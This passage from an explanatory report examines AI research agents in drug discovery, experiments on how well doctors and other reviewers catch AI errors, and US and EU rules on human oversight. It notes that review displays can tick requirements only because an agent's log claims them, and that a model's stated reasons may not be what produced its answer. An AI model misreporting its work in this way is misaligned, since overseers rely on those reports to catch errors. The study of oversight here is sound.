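Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, comes closer to such a test because people tested its proposals in the laboratory. Its subject was dry AMD, the form of the disease without abnormal blood vessels. The table shows the division of work described in *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | What Robin did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | – | Chose dry AMD |
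| Mechanism | Reviewed 151 papers and proposed helping a layer of retinal cells to clear away debris | Replaced the suggested test material with fluorescent beads, which were easier to obtain |
| First drugs | Proposed and ranked 30 candidates | Tested the top five |
| Analysis | Wrote and ran the code, and interpreted the results | Specified the type of analysis and analysed the data separately |
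| Follow-up | Proposed a gene-activity experiment and a second set of drugs | Ran the experiment and tested ten of the drugs |

In the first round, the research compound Y-27632 increased the cells' uptake of beads. Robin then proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug with a similar action, and it had a larger effect. In the gene-activity experiment, Y-27632 roughly tripled the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells export fats and may be a new target for treatment.

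The size of ripasudil's effect depends on who did the analysis. In the preprint, Robin's analysis gave a 7.5-fold increase over untreated cells, while the human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75-fold. A later account, *Put the Lab in the Loop*, gives 1.89-fold for the agent and 1.75-fold for people. All the figures show an increase, but a gap as large as the preprint's might change which drug a laboratory pursued. Ghareeb and colleagues don't explain the gap, but they note that analysts make different choices about which recorded events to count as single living cells, and that the agent's own results vary between runs.

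To deal with that variation, Robin can analyse the same data up to ten times and combine the results. It ran eight analyses of the gene-activity data and looked for genes that most of them identified. The separate human analysis was the better safeguard because it could also reveal an error that all the runs shared.

In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), Robin's developers describe the intellectual side of the work as "entirely AI-driven". That seems too strong, because the preprint shows that the data-analysis agent relied heavily on prompts refined by experts. One of the papers in Robin's search had also already reported that Y-27632 helps retinal cells from human donors take up material. Robin newly connected this finding to dry AMD and identified an existing eye drug that might have the same effect.

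*Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026, with further tests in human retinal cells and another candidate, an experimental drug called KL001. Nobody had yet tested the proposed treatments in patients with dry AMD. According to Nature Asia, they would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### The AI co-scientist and the Virtual Lab

Google's AI co-scientist, which appeared in *Nature* on the same day, covers less of the research process, and scientists test its ideas. It generates hypotheses through repeated rounds of reasoning but does not carry out or analyse experiments, according to Mitchener and colleagues.

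The consultancy McKinsey's *From linear gates to learning loops* summarises the system's results in three areas. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system proposed existing drugs and drug combinations, several of which selectively killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. It also suggested new targets for treating liver scarring. Its explanation of how genes for antibiotic resistance move between bacteria matched laboratory findings that the researchers had not yet published.

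These tests differ in strength. Killing cancer cells in a dish is direct evidence that a drug has an effect, although many drugs that pass this test later fail in patients. The system that matched unpublished findings probably did not simply copy the final paper. But the scientists already knew that their question had an interesting answer, and choosing such a question is a large part of research. To judge the match, a reader would also need to know how many other explanations the system offered.

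The Virtual Lab gives its agents different scientific specialities. Mitchener and colleagues credit it with designing new nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19, but say that it cannot explore a dataset. In McKinsey's *James Zou on integrating AI agents into biology R&D and drug discovery*, Zou describes a kind of school where such agents retrain themselves on papers from their field and must pass quizzes set by other agents before they join the lab. Passing is some evidence that an agent has absorbed the papers, but the quizzes do not test whether it can design a working molecule.

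Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Virtual Biotech* (2026) reported that by September 2026, scientists had extended the idea of agents as colleagues to a whole research-based drug company, the Virtual Biotech. What happens to an early mistake matters more as such a system covers more stages without a person in between.

### A small mistake carried forward

In the trade publication BioPharma Dive, Mukherjee (2026), *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, reports on a chemistry agent working on a routine safety question, whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and kept working. Mukherjee is concerned about what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

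The benchmark *TxBench-PP* (2026) documents examples of agent errors in drug research. In one task, an agent analysed a CRISPR screen, an experiment that disables genes one at a time to find those that cells need to survive. Short guide sequences direct the cuts that disable each gene. Some guides match several places in the genome, so they can damage related genes at once and make a gene look essential when it is not. The agent did not remove these guides before combining the results for each gene, so its list contained many false hits. Anyone who chose a drug target from that list could have spent months on the wrong gene.

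In another task, a laboratory had measured how strongly a compound bound to a panel of enzymes. Eight enzymes bound it strongly, with a clear gap between them and the rest. The agent carried forward all 33 that showed any binding, which would have given the next team 25 enzymes to follow up without good reason. Researchers read 1,834 failed attempts on the benchmark. Of those with an identifiable scientific error, 71% involved a mistake of method or a badly chosen cut-off, like these two. Output with such mistakes is still in the right format, so the next program accepts it.

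*Mozi* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with a longer chain of steps. Many genes produce several versions of a protein, and an agent might select a version that plays no part in the disease. It could then use hours of computing time searching for molecules that bind to that version. Even if every later calculation were correct, the molecules would be useless for treating the disease. Checking the protein before the search would take far less effort than discovering the mistake afterwards.

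### Successes without a failure rate

Robin showed that an agent can propose a drug that affects human retinal cells as predicted, but measuring how often agents succeed requires counting all the attempts.

Suppose that an agent has a 5% chance of producing a publishable finding each time someone uses it. If 20 teams each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

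If only the successful team publishes, readers see one success in one attempt, just as they would if the agent worked every time.

The published papers contain hints of such hidden attempts. For three of the seven Kosmos discoveries, Mitchener and colleagues mention preliminary runs whose directions and results varied with how people had prepared the data, but they do not show those results. They also say that separate runs may not make the same discoveries. Robin produced hypotheses for ten diseases besides dry AMD, but the preprint reports laboratory tests only for dry AMD.

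Most of the studies also lack a comparison group. People tested 15 of Robin's drug suggestions over the two rounds, and the accounts highlight two that worked. To judge whether this is a good rate, we would need to know how many drugs would have passed the same test if a specialist had chosen 15, or if they had been chosen at random. Without that comparison, the experiment provides stronger evidence for the drugs than for Robin's skill at choosing them.

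An agent that relies on the literature may propose an idea that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned without publishing the results. The *Nature* papers on Robin and the co-scientist both call for better access to negative and unpublished results, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

A team could measure the success rate by fixing a list of research questions in advance, running the agent on all of them and reporting every outcome. Ideally, specialists would work on the same questions separately. The eye-disease study did part of this for a single dataset, reporting all 27 runs, including the one that produced nothing.

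## Studies of people checking AI output

People who review AI output catch some of its errors but miss many, and doctors' accuracy tends to drop when the AI's advice is wrong. Experience offers some protection, but few experiments have tested remedies directly. There seems to be no published trial in which laboratory scientists check an agent's analysis for errors.

### Reading an agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites and runs code. Magentic-UI's display lists every step, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

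In the first study, participants gave the agent everyday tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

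The second study tested three shorter summaries. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right. One summary was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and another was a written justification with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers (%) | Correct judgements of right answers (%) | Average time (minutes) |
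|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 | 92 | 6.5 |
| Written justification | 52 | 83 | 6.5 |
| Specification | 65 | 100 | 8.7 |

The specification gave the best results but took the longest. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. That is a poor test because a process can seem sensible and still contain a mistake in one step, as it did in the eye-disease study.

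In the third study, the team made a new display that linked a specification to the full log, and compared it with the original. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Judging by the paper's averages, people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them find more errors. The small gain came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the original display. The new display did seem to help people find errors faster (230 seconds instead of 271), but it also made them more confident when they missed one (an average of 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale). Both estimates are rough because the study was so small.

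These numbers also show what review achieved. If a share $e$ of the agent's answers are wrong, and reviewers recognise a share $d$ of the wrong answers and reject a share $f$ of the right ones, then the share of approved answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-f)}.$$

With the new display, $e$ was 0.5, $d$ was 13/24 and $f$ was zero, so review lowered the error rate from 50% of all answers to 31% of approved answers. That is useful but far from enough for a research result. If the agent had been wrong 10% of the time and people had reviewed its answers equally well, about 5% of the approved answers would have been wrong.

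The researchers wrote the requirements and highlights by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the agent falsely wrote in its log that the answer met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. In the colitis example, a similar display could show a tick beside "samples matched to labels" only because the agent wrote that it had matched them.

Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Repeating a web search takes a few minutes, but few people would repeat a day-long analysis to check it.

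People who supervise agents at work also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Because code written by an agent is hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But the faulty steroid program had passed its tests too. The interviews did not measure how many errors the developers missed.

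### Wrong suggestions in radiology

Radiology provides some of the clearest experiments on automation bias, because researchers can choose which suggestions are wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

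| Experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. The study compared different mammograms, so the images themselves could explain some of the gap.

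In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The first objection applies less to agents that carry out whole biomedical analyses, because even the best fail to reproduce about half of a published study's results.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a second experiment, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). They assessed the same scans with and without AI, which avoids the problem of different images. Some scans contained a harmless feature that the AI marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The figure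 fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Experience may fully protect reviewers from this bias in some tasks, though nine readers are too few to be sure.

An AI system can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it is the closest of these experiments to the silent failures in ToolUniverse.

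In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI, so replacing the AI with a confident colleague might not prevent these errors.

### Doctors with a chatbot

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

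Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The results were similar for senior doctors and trainees, and for frequent and infrequent users of chatbots. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, but doctors with access to it gained little from its better answers.

The trial did not test why, and the model's score rests on only three runs of six cases. The researchers had refined the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own, so some doctors may never have received the better answers. Or the doctors may have seen good suggestions and dismissed them. Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.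 It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

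Doctors given unaltered chatbot advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If the averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three without planted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

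*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a design that helps separate these effects. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctor could not see its suggestions in about half of them.

The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain for the first diagnosis on the list was smaller and could be due to chance. The doctors could not look anything up in either condition, so the assistant might add less in a normal clinic. The team deliberately used difficult cases, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

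When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it also gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. So most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would probably have occurred even if doctors had not seen them. The 17-point difference suggests automation bias, but the trial was too small to establish it. The assistant may have helped on average and still misled doctors in particular cases, which average accuracy alone would not show.

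### Whether explanations help reviewers

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's explanation helps a reviewer notice a mistake or makes the mistake more convincing. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no help, and the other three groups saw GPT-4's output in different formats.

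The table shows how often GPT-4 was right, how many percentage points each group gained over the control group, and how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when it was wrong.

| Format | GPT-4 correct (%) | Gain over no help (points) | Agreement with wrong diagnoses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75 | 5.0 | 25–31 |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65 for the first, 80 for any of the five | 2.5 | 63–80 |
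| Step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 30 |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain and the only statistically significant one. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column does not support this well, because radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw almost none. As in the simulated consultations, some of them may have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own. The comparison is also rough because GPT-4 was wrong about different patients in each format.

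Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Among patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with five diagnoses and 89.6% with one. The reasoning had no significant advantage in that analysis, but the analysis excluded the patients for whom the format might have mattered most. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the group with the reasoning still did best.

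There is some evidence that written reasoning helps doctors use a model's advice, but less evidence that it helps them reject bad advice. This experiment did not test whether the reasoning was faithful. The result for five diagnoses suggests that intuitive designs may not work as expected. Doctors often list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, yet agreement with GPT-4's wrong first choice was highest when five diagnoses were listed.

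### Training and answering first

In these experiments, even trained and experienced people often accepted wrong output. This could mean that human review is weak protection, or that the experiments tested review under poor conditions and better preparation or task design would improve it. The second interpretation is plausible, but the evidence differs greatly from one remedy to another.

The most impressive result came from doctors trained to use language models. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 such doctors in Pakistan worked through up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points, compared with 2 points in the US trial, where the doctors had received no such training.

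However, both groups had taken the training, so the 27.5 points measure the benefit of the model for trained doctors. The doctors without the model scored 42.6%, against 74% for their counterparts in the US trial, so they had more room to improve. The model alone outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 points.

The trial with planted errors also had no untrained group. As Sánchez notes, it shows that training did not prevent the harm, but it can't show whether training reduced it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to trained and untrained doctors.

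A second remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) because people are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming a view. Recording answers first also leaves a record of which ones reviewers changed.

In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about risk and treatment, then reconsidered their answers after reading GPT-4's advice. Because every doctor followed this order, the study cannot show whether answering first works better than seeing the advice first.

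For data analysis, the closest evidence comes from Robin's ripasudil experiment, where a separate human analysis found a much smaller effect than the agent had. A separate analysis takes nearly as much work as doing without the agent, so a laboratory could probably do one only for a few important results.

### Making output easier to check

Some of the strongest evidence that doctors can work well with AI comes from tasks where the AI points to a place in an image. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. In a colonoscopy trial, real-time AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

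Sánchez suggests that these tasks go well because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trials did not test this hypothesis, but it fits a finding reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. The trials measured the overall benefit of AI, so they do not show what share of its errors the doctors caught.

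If the hypothesis is right, the form of an agent's output matters. In the colitis example, a reviewer could check the labels in about a minute from a table showing each sample's identifier beside the label used in the analysis, but could not check them from a paragraph stating that the agent had verified them.

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch proposed three other safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023): showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of them. Showing confidence may help little with language models, because the confidence percentages they generate are often a poor guide to whether their answers are correct.

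Mitchell and colleagues list many more options, such as regular breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and giving final approval to someone who does not benefit from it. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses one might take a break or receive more training. Planting errors would directly measure how well review works in a particular laboratory, but they acknowledge that it is also a form of workplace surveillance. They argue for these measures but did not test them on people who supervise agents. They also cite early evidence that people may like a system less when it reduces their overreliance.

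### Whether long use weakens review

Hour-long experiments cannot show what happens to reviewers over months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising automated systems gradually erodes the attention and skill that supervision requires. As an agent does more of the work, people get less practice at the tasks they are supposed to judge.

The most direct medical evidence comes from four centres in Poland that had introduced AI into colonoscopy. According to Sánchez, when 19 experienced doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop could reflect a loss of skill or vigilance, but procedures were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so it could also reflect a change in the patients.

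Surveys provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, office workers who had more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show whether the confidence or the reduced critical thinking came first. People may also sensibly put less effort into tasks that AI handles well.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that search engine users judge a page of results, while agent users decide whether to approve a series of actions that may still be under way. This difference makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out.

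### What scientists want to check

Ai2, a research institute that builds AI tools for science, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences about what they would need to trust agents with their own studies. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (Ai2, 2026) groups their answers under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several scientists said they check AI answers against the original publications. Ai2 concludes that researchers may need to know which sources an agent omitted, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed.

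A reader can answer only some of these questions from a normal log. The log can show which files the agent opened, and a careful reader can compare the code with the requested method. But it does not list papers the agent never found or database fields that a wrapper removed. Participants who tested Magentic-UI had a similar complaint. They wanted to see the agent's unsuccessful searches and the other sources it could have used.

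Some of the scientists also worried about their own expertise. One early-career biologist limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Interviews like these show what scientists say they would check, but not what they do under time pressure. In the Magentic-UI studies, several people had doubts about the agent's process but decided not to investigate.

### How far the results apply to laboratory scientists

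None of these experiments asked laboratory scientists to find errors in an agent's data analysis. Scientists probably have the same general tendencies, because doctors and office workers both accepted wrong output that looked reasonable, but the size of the effect may be quite different.

Scientists are in some ways better placed to check AI output than a radiologist with a queue of scans. They can usually take more time, rerun the code, try another dataset or test a prediction in the laboratory. These checks produce new evidence, which none of the radiologists could obtain.

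In other ways, their task is harder. A radiologist can see the whole image, but few people would read all the code from a Kosmos run. A biologist may also recognise a strange result, like the reversed one in the eye-disease study, without being able to find its cause in the code. And if a wrong result matches the biologist's expectations, there seems to be no reason to look for an error.

A trial could measure this by giving scientists the same set of analyses, some with known errors, and counting the errors they catch and the correct results they reject. The eye-disease study already provides much of the material, because its researchers recorded what went wrong in many of the agent's analyses.

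## What regulators and journals require of human supervisors

Regulators and journals hold people responsible for the output of AI systems, but few of their rules require evidence that those people can catch errors in it. As of December 2026, US and European rules on AI do not cover most exploratory research. Requirements are stricter when a result supports a drug application or guides patient care, although the European Union's oversight duties for AI in medical devices will not apply until August 2028.

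Suppose a company's agent analyses DNA and medical records from people with ulcerative colitis and proposes that patients with a particular genetic variant would benefit most from an experimental drug. The company might use this proposal to plan more research and then to choose patients for a trial, and hospitals might eventually use it to choose treatments, with different rules applying at each stage.

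### Exploratory research

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output (*Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). An agent that a university builds only for its own biology research would probably qualify. A general-purpose product such as ChatGPT probably would not, because its maker sells it for many other uses. Even so, using ChatGPT to look for a patient group would probably not trigger the Act's strictest duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices.

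The Act also excludes research, development and prototyping before a system reaches the market, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The company could therefore develop patient-selection software without meeting the Act's requirements until it sells the software or puts it into use. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and data protection law still applies to the patients' records.

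The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI that produces evidence for decisions about drugs. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes uses such as drafting a regulatory submission, if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

At this stage, checking the agent's work is largely up to the company. A mistake such as matching DNA samples to the wrong medical records could still carry over into the design of a trial.

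### Evidence for a drug application

FDA's draft guidance applies once the company uses AI to produce evidence for regulators about the drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It judges a model's credibility for a particular context of use, which means the model's role in answering a specific question. A model can be credible enough for one use and not for another. FDA recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question.
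2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help answer the question.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk of using a model depends on how much a decision relies on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home instead. The risk is high because the decision would rest on the model alone, and a wrong decision could leave someone without treatment during a dangerous reaction.

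In the other example, a model checks images of every vial of an injectable drug to see whether it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. Because the decision doesn't rest on the model alone, FDA rates the risk as medium.

The extra safeguard for the vials is an independent measurement. A company could argue that a scientist's approval of an agent's output lowers the risk in the same way only by assuming that the scientist would notice a wrong answer. Someone who reads the agent's report and usually accepts it adds much less evidence than a second measurement.

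In the colitis trial, the risk would be high if the agent alone decided which patients could take part and a wrong choice could seriously harm them. It would be lower if the agent had only suggested the variant, the company had confirmed the link in separate data with a standard statistical program, and a validated laboratory test identified the carriers. The company might then be unsure whether the agent's early work counts as drug discovery or as evidence for the application, a question FDA encourages companies to raise early.

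For a high-risk model, FDA may request details of its design, training data and testing. A company that builds its agent on a commercial language model may not be able to supply all of this, because developers often keep training data secret. The draft also warns that a model's performance can change when new data differ from its training data. An agent's underlying model or one of its database wrappers may also change between the analysis and the application.

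FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal requirements. FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The commissioner who had promoted AI at the agency and its chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, said it is unclear who now leads the agency's AI work (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority.

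(Anyone looking for these rules should know that FDA now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. *FDA and Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that both terms may appear during the change.)

### Joint principles from Europe and the United States

On 14 January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten short, general principles for AI that generates evidence about medicines. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls, for example, for a clear context of use and for oversight in proportion to the risk. EMA describes the principles as covering early research as well as trials and manufacturing, so they may apply to earlier stages of research than FDA's draft guidance does.

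Two of the principles matter most for people who supervise agents. One calls for traceable, verifiable records of data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions. For the colitis agent, this would mean keeping the code, the database queries and the rules for excluding patients, as well as the final report.

The other calls for tests of the complete system, "including human-AI interactions". This comes closer than most of the rules to requiring a check of whether reviewers catch errors. A company could meet it by planting errors for its reviewers to find. However, the principles do not prescribe a test or set a limit on missed errors.

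The EMA says work on EU guidelines is under way. The law firm Simmons & Simmons expects most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements (*The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles*, 2026), so the guidelines may affect drug developers more than the Act does.

### Software for patient care in the United States

If hospitals start using the agent's finding to choose treatments, the software may count as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final guidance on when it does not. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

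- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces and DNA sequences.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

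Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. The table shows how FDA (2026) treats several kinds of software for professionals.

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Lists approved lung cancer drugs after a doctor enters the result of an authorised mutation test | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements |
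| Predicts the risk of heart problems in the next 24 hours from the same information | Device |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems, but also uses genetic variants of no established relevance | Device |
| Analyses DNA sequences to identify mutations | Device |

Colitis software that read a patient's DNA data and recommended the drug would therefore be a device. If FDA had approved the drug and authorised a laboratory test for the variant, a program that listed approved treatments after a doctor entered the test result might fall outside device regulation, like the lung cancer software in the table. The two colitis programs would rely on the same scientific claim.

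The fourth condition relies heavily on the reviewer. FDA recommends meeting it with a plain-language account of the software's inputs, its method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The output should also show problems with the patient's data, such as missing or corrupted values. This would help with some silent failures, but only if the software detects them. In the ToolUniverse audit, wrappers removed fields without any sign that they were missing.

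FDA distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause, following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth condition because a doctor would have too little time to review the recommendation. The National Law Review reports that, under the 2026 guidance, FDA also considers how automated the software is.

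FDA seems to assume that a doctor with enough time and information will usually review advice well. The experiments with doctors give reason to doubt this, because many accepted wrong suggestions outside emergencies. FDA says developers may need usability tests in some cases, but it does not routinely ask them to measure how often doctors catch errors. The reasons a language model writes down may not be what produced its recommendation, which also makes its advice harder to review.

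These rules may change for language models. The FDA has asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach to devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

In Europe, software that recommends the colitis drug would probably be a medical device. It would also be a high-risk system under the AI Act if device law required an outside body to assess it. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what human oversight of such systems must involve. The developer has to design the system so that the people who oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate:

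- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. When a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, the article requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It does not require a second person to confirm a medical recommendation.

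The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and credit, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028. Existing medical device law still applies.

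The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national assessment procedures were not ready in time. It also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the duties for medical software could change before 2028. In a change that affects the people who supervise AI, organisations that previously had to ensure their staff had enough AI literacy now have to take measures to support its development.

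Article 14 can require a developer to make oversight possible, but it's hard to show that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address this requirement. An inspector can confirm that the colitis software has an override button and a warning about automation bias, but someone would have to show doctors wrong recommendations to find out whether they would override them.

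In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act makes the provider, usually the developer, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. But the hospital that deploys the software decides how many recommendations each doctor reviews and how much time they have. A warning from the developer may do little to help a doctor with a long queue of patients.

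### Disclosure and authorship
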